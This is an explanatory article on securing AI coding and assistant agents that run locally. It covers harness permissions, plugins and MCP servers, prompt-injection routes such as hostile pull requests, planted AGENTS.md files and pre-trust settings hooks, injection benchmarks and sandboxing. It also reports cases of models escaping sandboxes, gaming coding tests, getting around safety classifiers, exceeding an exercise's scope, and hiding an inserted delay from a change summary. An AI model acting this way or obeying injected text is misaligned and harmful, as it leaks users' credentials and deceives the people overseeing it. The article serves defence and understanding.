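# Securing AI agents that run on a user's own machine: isolation, human approval, and the vetting of plugins and MCP servers

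## What a local agent harness is and what it can reach

An AI agent is a system in which a language model uses tools to carry out tasks for a person, such as searching a folder, running a program's tests, updating a calendar or answering email. The model produces only text, so it needs a program around it, called the agent harness, to give it tools, run its commands and return the results. Some harnesses run on an AI company's servers. Others run on the user's own computer, where they can usually do whatever the user can do. A local harness raises a security problem that most older software did not, because its next action depends on text it has just read, which a stranger may have written. Public guidance repeatedly recommends isolating the agent from most of the machine, requiring a person's approval for its more serious actions, and vetting the add-ons that extend it.

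Definitions of "harness" vary slightly. In Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, it means the layer that provides the tools and manages what the model sees. *A Security Framework for Coding Agents and their Harnesses* (2026), from the security firm HiddenLayer, also includes add-ons. The narrower sense is more useful for defence because different people write the add-ons, and a user can refuse one and still use the program.

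### The agent loop

A session begins when the user types a request. The harness sends the model that request together with its standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far. Anthropic sets out what follows for Claude Code, its coding agent, and other harnesses work in much the same way:

1. The model responds with text, with one or more tool calls, or with both. A tool call is a structured request that names a tool and its inputs, such as a command to run or a file to open.
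2. The harness runs the tool and collects the output.
3. The output enters the model's context, which is all the text the model works from at its next step.
4. The model responds again, and the cycle repeats until a response contains no tool call. That last response is the answer the user sees.

Anthropic's worked example is a request to fix the failing tests in one file. In the first turn, the model calls a tool to run the tests, and three fail. In the second, it reads the file and its tests. In the third, it edits the file and reruns the tests, which now pass. In the final turn, it reports the result in text. Larger jobs can chain dozens of tool calls without user input unless the harness pauses to request it.

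The model can act on the machine only through the harness, which receives every tool call and can block it. When a call is blocked, the model gets a rejection message instead of a result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, therefore treats the harness as a natural control point for monitoring and enforcement. However, although the harness receives the command that starts a test run, it does not necessarily detect each file the tests then open.

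The user's request, tool descriptions, file contents and command output all reach the model as text in one context, and the model has no fully reliable way to distinguish an instruction from data that looks like one. Prompt injection exploits this with text that makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives in content the agent reads, such as a web page or a code comment.

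A smaller problem is that Claude Code replaces older messages with a summary as the context fills up, and Anthropic warns that instructions from early in a long conversation, such as "leave the other project alone", can get lost. A harness may also let the model make several tool calls without reading each result before the next call. Anthropic's *Run tool calls from code with Code Mode* describes an experimental feature, off by default, in which the model writes a short program that makes the calls in one step.

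### Why the agent has the user's permissions

Operating systems on personal computers decide access mainly by user account. A program runs under the account of the person who starts it and can open any file that person can. Anything the program starts normally runs under the same account. This suits text editors and backup tools, which need to open their user's files, and it assumes that a program does roughly what its user wants.

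A harness is another program of this sort. Anthropic says of Claude Code, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) describes similar access for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, in *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026). According to IMDA, OpenClaw by default inherits the privileges of the account that installs it and can open files anywhere on the computer, including the keys and login tokens it stores, unless the user turns on sandboxing.

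A local agent also inherits access to other systems, because people keep the keys and tokens for those systems on their computers, and whoever presents the right one is let in. In a February 2026 post on running OpenClaw safely, Microsoft therefore describes the agent as inheriting the trust of the machine and of every identity it can use. Those identities are often more valuable than the host, meaning the user's own computer and operating system.

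### A laptop and a pull request

A developer's laptop holds the folder of the project she is working on, the folders of several other projects, an SSH key (a file that proves her identity to other computers), and credentials for the cloud account where her company's servers run. In the browser, she is logged in to her email and to the site that hosts the code. She asks an agent to review a pull request, which is a change to the project's code that someone else has proposed, with a description and perhaps a discussion attached. That person may be a colleague or, on an open-source project, a stranger.

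The review calls for rather little. The agent has to read the proposed change and the code around it, possibly run the tests, and write some comments. If nothing restricts it beyond the developer's own account, it can reach:

- the project folder, for reading and writing, with its version history and any unfinished changes
- the other projects, and every other document she can open
- the SSH key, and through it the servers and code repositories that accept it (a passphrase on the key would get in the way)
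- the cloud credentials, and so whatever servers, databases and backups they govern
- the browser's stored data, some of it encrypted, and her live sessions if she has connected the agent to the browser
- the harness's own settings, its saved memory and the transcripts of earlier sessions, which Claude Code keeps as plain text on the disk
- the programs installed on the laptop, the internet, and other devices on the local network

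The review needs the project folder and a connection to the code host. The rest comes with the account.

### Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw

How much of that list an agent can reach by default depends on the harness, and the three harnesses that appear most often in the public record have different defaults.

Anthropic's *Overview* describes Claude Code as an "agentic coding tool" that reads a codebase, edits files and runs commands. It works in a terminal, a code editor, a desktop app or a browser. When it starts, it can use the command line and access the current folder and its subfolders, as well as files elsewhere with the user's permission. In *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, the University of Vermont warns its users that the program comes with no file restrictions configured, so a shell command can reach protected data or authentication keys. Claude Code includes a sandbox for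 the commands it runs. Anthropic states that when the sandbox is on, commands can by default write only within the working folder but can still read the entire computer, except for certain denied directories. Anthropic adds that built-in tools and several kinds of add-on run outside the sandbox.

Claude Code's permission mode is the main limit on its access to the rest of the laptop. In manual mode, the harness prompts the user before editing files or running shell commands. In auto mode, a separate classifier screens most actions without involving the user and blocks those it classifies as risky. According to Anthropic's documentation, interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code have started in auto mode by default since version 2.1.283. Earlier versions did so only on certain subscription plans.

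Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, available as an app, an editor extension, a command-line program and a cloud service. Its local defaults are tighter. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it runs with network access off and inside a sandbox that the operating system enforces, with an approval policy that determines when it must stop and ask. The usual mode for local work lets it read files, edit within the project folder and run routine commands there. OpenAI reserves a mode without file or network boundaries for users who deliberately choose full access. Reading seems to be less restricted here too. OpenAI offers a separate setting to make local secrets unreadable, which suggests that the default may leave some of them readable. With the network off, a command that Codex runs cannot fetch the pull request, so the developer has to download it first or grant an exception.

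OpenClaw is more a general personal assistant than a coding tool. Its users talk to it through chat services such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, and it can read their files, watch their inboxes and act in their accounts. It began as a hobby project and was first released in November 2025. Writing for the OpenClaw Foundation, Rudolph reports in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (2026) that 933 people contributed to version 2.0, released on 30 August 2026. That release contained roughly half of all the code changes ever merged into the project. First-time installation now uses what is already on the computer, including existing ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions and access keys, which makes setup faster and ties the agent to the owner's credentials from the start. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) lists security, plugins and skills among the parts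 that changed. OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) later added full backups and a way to discover installed skills.

### MCP servers, skills and plugins

Few people use a harness as it comes. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024, lets harnesses connect to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers such tools or data, either on the user's machine or hosted elsewhere. The US National Security Agency's information sheet *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes the path of a request. The model formulates the request, a client library inside the application translates it into a protocol message, and the server matches the message to one of its tools. The result returns the same way. Anthropic notes that, with suitable servers, Claude Code can read design documents in Google Drive or update tickets in the project tracker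 Jira.

A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that teaches an agent a task. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, an MCP server adds tools to Claude Code, whereas a skill runs through an existing tool. Claude Code shows the model a short description of each skill at the start of a session and loads the full text only when the model uses the skill. A plugin is an installable package that adds any combination of skills, commands, automatic scripts and MCP servers to a harness.

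On the laptop, a skill might hold the team's rules for reviewing code, and an MCP server might let the agent post its comments on the code host. A plugin could install both at once, along with a script that runs before every tool call. A skill can do harm even though it is mostly prose, because the agent acts on that prose with all the tools it has, and any scripts run under the developer's account. This is why Microsoft equates installing a skill with installing privileged code. An MCP server on the laptop is another program with the developer's permissions. A hosted server cannot access her disk by itself, but it receives whatever the harness sends and may hold a token for one of her online accounts.

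### Local and hosted agents

The same loop can run on a provider's machine. Anthropic says Claude Code's cloud sessions use environments that shut down automatically when the session ends. For the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI lets the user choose between full internet access and a list of permitted domains. A hosted agent that reviewed the pull request would work on a copy of the code, with whatever accounts the developer had connected to it, and could not reach the SSH key on her disk.

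It could still do harm through those connected accounts, so the difference is partly in who is responsible for security. Microsoft argues that security work for a managed service centres on what the agent's identity may do and which data it may see, because the provider looks after the machine and its updates. Whoever hosts an agent must also secure the computer, the plugins and the agent's saved state.

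A harness is "local" if its commands run on the user's own machine, even if the user controls it from elsewhere. Claude Code's remote-control feature, for example, lets a user work from a web page while all the code runs and all the files stay on their machine. A local harness still usually sends data out. Unless the model also runs on the machine, the harness sends the user's messages and the files the agent reads to the model's provider as context, and IMDA cautions that this can happen without the user's explicit awareness.

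### The vocabulary of the defences

A sandbox, as used above, is a set of limits the operating system enforces on the files, network and other resources a process can use. A container is an isolated environment with its own view of files and processes, though it normally shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own kernel, separated from the host by a layer of software called a hypervisor. Egress control limits which outside addresses or services the agent's environment may contact.

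All four serve least privilege, the principle of giving a program only the access its task needs. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes how to apply this in Codex with a named profile that combines rules on files with rules on network destinations. A read-only profile would suit much of the pull request review. Least privilege reduces the blast radius, which is the most damage an agent could do if it were compromised or made a mistake. If the agent has the developer's full permissions, the blast radius includes her company's cloud servers.

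A consequential action is one that has a high impact or is hard to reverse. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written jointly with agencies from four other countries, gives system resets and the deletion of critical records as examples. Editing a file in the project folder is usually less serious, since Claude Code takes a snapshot before each of its own edits and can restore it, but these snapshots can't bring back a deleted cloud database. Harnesses can hold consequential actions until a person approves them, but people tend to read permission requests less carefully as the number of requests grows, which is called approval fatigue.

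Two more terms are used in vetting add-ons. An allow list names the permitted tools, versions, commands or addresses, and everything not on it is blocked. Pinning fixes a component to one exact, reviewed version so that it cannot change unnoticed.

### The main guidance and its force

Five documents from 2026 supply most of the official and industry advice. The joint guidance comes from the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the NSA in the United States, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

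| Issuer | Date | Audience | Status on its own terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19 February 2026 | Security teams whose organisations run or are considering OpenClaw | A company's recommendations |
| Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies | Around 1 May 2026 | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | General guidance, expressly not legal advice |
| IMDA | 14 May 2026 | Individuals and enterprises that use OpenClaw | Practices that users "can consider adopting" |
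| NSA | May 2026, version 1.0 | Organisations adopting MCP, above all in US national security and defence | Recommendations, offered "as is" |
| Frontier Model Forum | 3 June 2026 | Developers, deployers and users of agents | An industry body's preliminary overview |

None of the five creates a legal duty by its own terms, but an employer or a contract could make any of them a requirement. Most address organisations with security staff. Only IMDA also addresses the individual user at some length, and that reader is closest to the developer with her laptop. Microsoft and IMDA wrote about OpenClaw before version 2.0, so their account of its default settings needs checking against the current release. Their point about inherited permissions depends less on the version, because it follows from how operating systems treat any program that a user starts.

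## How harm reaches the user's machine

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* lists three reasons an agent with the developer's permissions can do damage: user misuse, where a person maliciously or carelessly directs the agent to do something harmful; model misbehaviour, where the agent takes a harmful action that nobody requested; and external attackers, who reach the agent through its tools, files or network connection. A defence can work well against one cause and do nothing about another. Training a model to refuse requests for malware, for example, does not stop it from deleting the wrong folder by mistake. Limits on what the agent can reach apply whatever the cause, so nobody can steal a credential from the agent's environment if it never enters that environment.

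### Careless and malicious requests

Some users tell the agent to bypass a check they find annoying, some have it run a destructive command they don't understand, and a few intend harm. On a developer's own laptop, carelessness is more likely than malice. Suppose a developer's disk is full and she asks the agent to free some space. The agent proposes deleting several large folders, and she agrees without noticing that one of them holds the only copy of last month's work. Claude Code's snapshots of its own edits would probably not let her recover it.

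The model's own refusals prevent a fair amount of deliberate misuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a test with 61 requests that break the company's usage policy, such as requests for malware. Anthropic ran each request ten times in Claude Code, without the extra safeguards it may apply in its products. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the time, and the earlier Opus 5 refused 83.6% of the time. Mythos 5.1 also helped with 98.4% of a matching set of legitimate but sensitive requests. Such refusals don't help in the case of the full disk, because deleting folders is a legitimate request and the danger depends on what the folders contain.

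### Harm that nobody asked for

Weaker models tend to misread a situation and make obvious errors. Stronger ones make fewer mistakes, but Anthropic finds them better at reaching a goal by unexpected paths, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Its Claude models have left a sandbox to finish a task, searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test, and worked out which benchmark they were taking to decrypt its answer key. In each case the model was trying to complete its task. On a developer's laptop, an agent asked to fix failing tests might discover that they need a database, find the developer's cloud credentials, and connect to the company's real database. The tests would then pass, but they would also overwrite customer records.

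Anthropic's newest models may escape sandboxes less often. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that the company found a lower tendency to do so in controlled tests of Mythos 5.2. Users of the publicly available Fable 5.2 probably benefit too, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that both are the same underlying model.

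Anthropic also monitors its models in internal use. It caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is a single model response, and one task can take dozens. Anthropic gives the same ceiling for Opus 5's attempts to get around classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. It judged that both models were trying to complete the user's task and had no separate goal. If the rate is just under 0.01%, a company whose agents produce a million completions a week could see nearly a hundred such cases, and more if monitoring misses some.

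The most serious public case occurred in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's public models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations. A code review gives a model far less reason to do this, but its scope, like that of the exercise, rests on instructions alone unless the agent's environment enforces it.

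### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

An attacker may be able to steal a developer's cloud credentials without breaking into her laptop, by writing text that her agent will read. This is called indirect prompt injection. For example, a stranger opens a pull request with a code comment that contains an instruction to collect credentials. When the developer asks her agent to review the pull request, the harness fetches the change, and the comment enters the model's context along with her request. If the model follows the comment, it opens the credentials file with one tool call and sends the contents to an outside address with another, and the operating system permits both.

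This takes the attacker little effort. Anthropic's *System Card* gives the example of an email with hidden text, which an attacker can send to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim. Any agent that reads private data and can act on the user's behalf is exposed.

Web pages are a second route for harm. Some websites publish a file called llms.txt, a guide to the site written for language models. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers found such files on 120 domains containing unclaimed references, which criminals could claim. An agent looking up how to install a testing tool might then follow outdated documentation to an attacker's package and install it under the developer's account.

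Tool results carry the same risk even when the tool itself is sound because, as Anthropic points out, auditing a connector does not audit the data it returns. A connector to a code host can pass every malware check and still load a README (a project's introductory file) containing an attacker's instructions into the model's context. A successful theft may be hard to detect afterwards, since the log shows an authorised request that worked. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect tool results as they arrive, although this adds delay and misses some attacks. An attacker can also put text in the add-on itself, either in a skill's instructions or in the description of an MCP server's tool.

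An agent that reviews source code can be attacked through that code. ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against* describes a demonstration by the AI Now Institute in which text in a third-party library led Claude Code and Codex to run malicious code. Both agents were in modes that let them approve their own commands.

Issue trackers, where users report bugs, are open to strangers by design. An agent told to fix an issue reads the report, its comments, and any linked documents or websites. Vaughan (2026), in *IssueTrojanBench*, summarises a benchmark by Singh, Yang and Chen of Concordia University, who created 696 hostile variants of six issues from two real open-source projects. Vaughan reports that 79% of attacks succeeded when they targeted AGENTS.md, a file that many coding agents read at the start of every session.

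### Instruction files

Developers write AGENTS.md files to tell coding agents about a project, such as how to run its tests and which conventions to follow. Codex and Cursor both use the format. Claude Code has its own version, CLAUDE.md, but since September 2026 it has also read AGENTS.md in folders that have no CLAUDE.md, according to *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026). An attacker gains more from writing in one of these files than in a code comment, because agents are supposed to follow instruction files but should treat comments as material to examine.

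NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* shows how a malicious library can plant a hostile instruction file. NVIDIA's security testers wrote such a library, built a small program that depended on it, and asked Codex to change the program's greeting. When the program ran, the library detected the Codex environment and wrote a new AGENTS.md. Codex followed the new file's instructions, inserted a five-minute delay into the program and left the delay out of its summary of the change. The code also contained a comment meant to stop other AI systems from mentioning the delay in summaries of the pull request.

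The test ran in an isolated environment, and the agent had no internet access. Neither limit prevented the harm, because it was in the code that Codex returned. A developer using Codex on a laptop would be merging a change that did not match its description.

NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI in July 2025. The following month, OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk beyond that of any compromised library, and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment because the attacker must already be running code in the project. This argument is strong on a personal computer, where a malicious library could steal the credentials directly, without involving an agent. With an agent, however, the attacker's change appears to come from a trusted assistant and carries a misleading summary. NVIDIA advises pinning exact library versions, restricting which configuration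 files an agent may read and write, and alerting on unexpected changes to those files.

### A planted file in the Downloads folder

Attackers can also deliver an instruction file without running any code on the machine first. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published in October 2026, describes an alert from a customer's computer, where the company's software had blocked a coding agent from installing function-color, a package already known to be malicious. The instruction came from an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder that was written to look like ordinary engineering notes, and nobody knew how it had got there.

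Forever attributes the risk to two behaviors that are harmless separately. Coding agents follow the instruction file in the folder where they start, and a web page can save a file to Downloads, with a name and contents its author chooses, without any click or approval from the user. An agent started in Downloads could therefore follow instructions written by the page's author. Operating systems refuse to run a downloaded program until the user approves it, but this protection doesn't cover text files.

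The researchers then tested how often the agents complied. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, reports the results:

- Codex, working from the attacker's own file, ran the malware in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these trials used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine. Codex follows an AGENTS.md only in a folder it trusts, but Downloads qualifies once the user has worked there.
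- Claude Code complied about 50% of the time with a different file, which the researchers wrote themselves. It sought a settings change that would send the agent's requests, and the user's login token with them, to an attacker's server. The researchers found Claude much harder to fool.

The two rates show that both agents often obey a hostile file in this position, but they can't be used to rank the products because the files and the goals were different. It is less clear how many people are exposed. Forever, which sells monitoring for AI agents to companies, says that about half of its customers run a coding agent inside Downloads and that roughly a quarter of agent sessions open a real browser, so a planted file can arrive with nobody at the screen. Those customers may well use agents more than most.

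Forever also seems to go too far in arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since an agent that follows its instruction file is working as designed. A harness could refuse to load instruction files from Downloads, or ask again when a new one appears in a folder the user trusted earlier. Until harnesses do something like this, the developer can easily protect herself by never starting an agent in Downloads. If a colleague sends her a file to work on, she can move it to an empty folder first.

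### Project settings and the trust prompt

The attacks described so far work only if the model follows an instruction, but settings files can do harm before the model has read anything. A project folder may contain settings for the harness, including hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder before it works there, so that a stranger's project cannot run its own hooks without their approval.

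Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported several vulnerabilities in Claude Code to Anthropic, three of which involved code that ran before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer downloads a repository to review a pull request, and the repository contains a settings file with a hook. Claude Code read project settings during startup, before showing the trust prompt, so the attacker's hook ran with the developer's permissions before she could refuse. In the other two cases, Claude Code also processed input from the folder before the user had decided whether to trust it.

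Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait until the user accepts the trust prompt before it reads or runs a project's own configuration. It advises anyone building a harness to treat opening a project, loading its configuration and listening for connections on localhost as they would treat a request from the internet.

The problem is older than agents. Code editors also read settings from the folders they open, and Google Cloud describes a malicious settings file that made the editor download and run code when a user opened the folder. Its analysts linked the file to a known group of attackers. Anthropic's three fixes did not end the problem for harnesses. Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* reports that Manifold Security found a related weakness in several of them. Claude Code, Cursor and Goose had patches by the time Manifold published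 its findings, although a second method still worked in Claude Code. Codex, Hermes Agent, Qwen Code and Grok Build were still vulnerable.

Manifold's attack works only if the project folder arrives as files, for example through a zip archive, a shared drive or a USB stick. It does not work on a project that the developer clones from a code host in the normal way. Colleagues often share work as files, so a clean copy from the code host is safer when one exists.

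Even when it works correctly, the trust prompt has another limit, because a folder's contents can change after the user trusts it. The Downloads attack on Codex depends on this, since the user trusted the folder before the hostile file arrived.

### Attacks that come through the user

In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested a simpler approach in a controlled internal exercise. The researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code, in what looked like a normal request from a colleague. Most of the prompt read like routine setup instructions, but one step had Claude read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt. Anthropic repeated it 25 times, and Claude completed the theft in 24.

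This is direct prompt injection, because the attacker's text reached the model as the user's own request. The 24 out of 25 figure measures how reliably one prompt worked once somebody had pasted it, but it doesn't measure how many employees would fall for the email.

Anthropic's defences in the model failed here because they rely on the user's intent. In the hostile pull request, a classifier can compare the developer's request for a review with the agent's attempt to send her credentials to a stranger, and the mismatch is a warning sign. In the phishing exercise, the user appeared to the harness to have asked for the credentials to go to that address, so there was no mismatch and the agent sent them. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor with the same script would have sent them too.

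A check could ignore intent and object to any transfer of credentials to an unfamiliar address. But because that rule concerns only the data and its destination, the environment can enforce it more dependably than a model can. Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have stopped this theft, by keeping the credentials file out of the agent's reach and blocking the outgoing request regardless of who asked for it.

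The exercise also shows that some cases don't fit neatly under any one of the three causes. The employee was careless, the model did as it was asked, and an attacker planned the whole thing. Afterwards, staff shared the working prompt on Slack, the company's internal chat service, until somebody pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack, so the direct injection could now become an indirect one. Anthropic added a distinctive string of characters to the discussion so that it could detect whether an agent picked up the prompt.

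### How an injection survives the session

An injection that exists only in the model's context disappears when the session ends. But harnesses keep a growing amount of material between sessions. Anthropic lists product memory, CLAUDE.md files, folders that users share with an agent, and the stored state of scheduled or long-running agents. If an attacker's text gets into any of these, the harness loads it again each time the agent starts.

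The pull request could work this way too. Suppose the hidden comment only tells the agent to add a line to the project's instruction file. The review looks normal, and the developer closes the session. A week later she asks for help with a deployment, which gives the agent a good reason to use her cloud credentials. The added line enters the context as one of her standing instructions, and nothing on her screen connects it with a stranger's pull request. If she has committed the file to the shared repository, her colleagues' agents are reading it too.

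An attack can reach further through an agent's configuration than through its memory. In Forever's study, the AGENTS.md file planted in Downloads first made Codex change its own settings, which Markovic notes apply to the whole computer. Every later Codex session then ran the attacker's command, whichever project the user had opened. Deleting the planted file would not have undone the change to the settings.

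Anthropic expects that checking stored text at the start of a session, before it reaches the model, will have to become more common. It also describes a weakness in systems where one agent delegates work to others. A helper agent can protect the main agent by reading untrusted pages and passing back only the facts. But if the main agent trusts its helpers more than it trusts raw tool results, a helper compromised by an injection can pass it on, and the main agent will give it more weight than if it had come directly from a tool.

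### How well models resist

Most of these routes depend on the model following the attacker's text, which newer models do far less often. The most widely cited figures come from Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions to attack AI models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time against Opus 4.5, and that 100 attempts raised the rate to 63%. Anthropic reports rates for the later Opus 4.7 of roughly 0.1% for one attempt and 5 to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts to what has failed.

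By mid-2026, Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score on that second test, Agent Red Teaming, and TechFeed reports that the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark replaced it. Gray Swan built the replacement with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several model developers. Its attacks came from a competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. Anthropic's *System Card* of September 2026 uses an enlarged edition with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, chosen because they worked against many models. The July figures below come from Schneier (2026), *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

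| Model | Edition of the benchmark | Success on one attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | September 2026 | 0.6% | 6.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 0.1% | 1.0% |

In the September edition, the best model from another company was Gemini 3.7 Flash, against which attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time within 15 attempts. Most others fell between 24% and 53%. Success rates also varied by task. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded most often when the agent was operating a graphical screen, at 4.1% within 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% for coding. In about half of the coding runs, a safety classifier had switched the work to the older Opus 4.8, but Fable 5.1 resisted attacks about equally well in the runs it completed itself.

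Opus 5 appears twice in the table, and its rate more than doubled between the two editions, presumably because of the new scenarios and attacks. A fixed collection of attacks measures resistance only to those attacks, and Anthropic warns that such collections can give a false sense of security.

The *System Card* therefore includes a harder test. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models as targets, and then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against newer models. Against Fable 5.1, the attacker succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios, and in 9.26% of all attempts. Probes that check tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them reduced this to 18 scenarios and 2.05% of attempts. Sonnet 5 is less capable but was more resistant, with successful attacks in seven scenarios without probes and five with them.

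These laboratory conditions favour the attacker. Outside a laboratory, few attackers can practise on the exact task their victim will set, and repeated failures may expose them. But someone who posts hostile text in public gets another attempt each time an agent reads it.

According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attacks succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's product safeguards in place. The September *System Card* reports that browser attacks developed against Opus 4.7 still succeed against more recent models when the additional safeguards are off. A user who runs a Claude model in another company's harness may not have those safeguards. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Schneier calls prevention impossible in the general case, but agrees that defences against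 specific attacks are improving quickly.

The benchmark's rates of 0.1% are far below the 50% and 90% in the Downloads study, most likely because the hostile text was in a different place. The benchmark puts it into material that the agent is processing, where recent models have learned to distrust instructions. Forever put it into a file that the agent is meant to obey. The phishing exercise put it into the user's own request, and Claude complied 24 times out of 25. A low benchmark score is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would handle an attacker who can write in either of those places. The score is irrelevant to the hooks that ran before the trust prompt, because no model was involved in running them.

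## Running the agent in a sandbox, container or virtual machine

Isolation restricts what an agent can reach, so it still helps when the model has followed a hostile instruction. The options range from restricting individual commands to running the agent on a separate computer. They differ in what enforces the boundary, how much of the host the agent still shares, and how much of the developer's usual setup stops working.

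NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains why a harness can't adequately enforce limits just by checking each command before running it. Once a command starts another program, the harness can't see or control what that program does, and attackers often use a permitted tool to reach a forbidden one. The operating system handles every request to open a file or a connection, so its limits apply to all the processes in a sandbox, however they started.

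### Operating-system sandboxes

macOS includes a sandboxing framework called Seatbelt. The harness launches a command with a profile, which lists what the command may do with files and the network, and the kernel refuses any request that breaks the profile. Programs that the command launches fall under the same rules. In the pull request review, the limits therefore apply to the test runner and to any of the stranger's code that the tests execute.

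On Linux, Claude Code and Codex both use bubblewrap, a small tool that gives a command its own view of the disk. According to *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex uses it to make the whole disk read-only except for the project folder, so a command can read the developer's other files but can't change them. Codex also uses seccomp, a kernel feature that filters system calls, the requests programs make to the kernel. Claude Code lets sandboxed commands reach the network only through a proxy, a relay program that checks each destination.

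Sandboxing agents has been harder on Windows. InfoQ (2026) reports that OpenAI's first Windows sandbox for Codex created an artificial security identity and gave it write access only to the project folder and other folders the user had listed. OpenAI wanted the sandbox to work without administrator rights. Claude Code has no sandbox for native Windows, so its Windows users need a container, a VM or WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows.

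An operating-system sandbox shares the host's kernel, its installed programs and often most of its files, so the developer's compilers and test tools work without a second installation. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes the loss of speed as minimal, with some file operations slightly slower. Mac users don't need to install anything. Linux users may need two extra packages, and recent versions of Ubuntu also need a change to a security policy.

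The larger drawback is that some tools stop working. According to Anthropic, Docker fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, most database drivers cannot connect, and Git on a Mac cannot reach a code host over SSH. If the project's tests need a database, the developer has to let that command run outside the sandbox, where it has her full permissions. Anthropic warns that exempting a script in the project folder is riskier than it looks, because the agent can edit the script.

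Claude Code's sandbox also covers only shell commands. The developer can put the file tools, hooks and local MCP servers behind the same limits by running the whole program inside Anthropic's sandbox runtime. The runtime also uses Seatbelt or bubblewrap, but it is still a research preview. Anthropic considers the per-command sandbox insufficient for fully unattended runs. NVIDIA likewise recommends sandboxing the whole editor and everything it starts.

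### Containers and intermediate kernels

A container starts from a nearly empty environment, and the user adds what the task needs. On Linux, containers rely on several kernel features. Namespaces give the processes inside a container their own process list, network connections and file system. Control groups cap the memory, processor time and other resources those processes can use. A system-call filter such as seccomp blocks requests to the kernel that the task should never need. The sample container in OpenClaw's *Configuration* has no network access and a read-only system disk, runs under an unprivileged account, and can use at most one gigabyte of memory, one processor and 256 processes.

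The developer's SSH key is not inside a container unless someone shares it. But the container still uses the host's kernel, and NVIDIA points out that agents run arbitrary code by design, so a flaw in that kernel could give such code control of the whole machine. The risk is somewhat lower on macOS and Windows, because Linux containers need a Linux kernel and Docker Desktop supplies one in a VM. The containers share that kernel rather than the laptop's.

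Containers run at close to normal speed, and the main burden is setting them up. Someone has to list the compilers, libraries and test tools that the project needs and keep the list current. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish example dev containers. A code editor manages these containers and mounts the project folder, making it appear inside them. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that if Codex runs in the container without its own sandbox, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including the user's Codex credentials. OpenAI advises using this setup only with trusted repositories, so it is a poor fit for code from a stranger's pull request.

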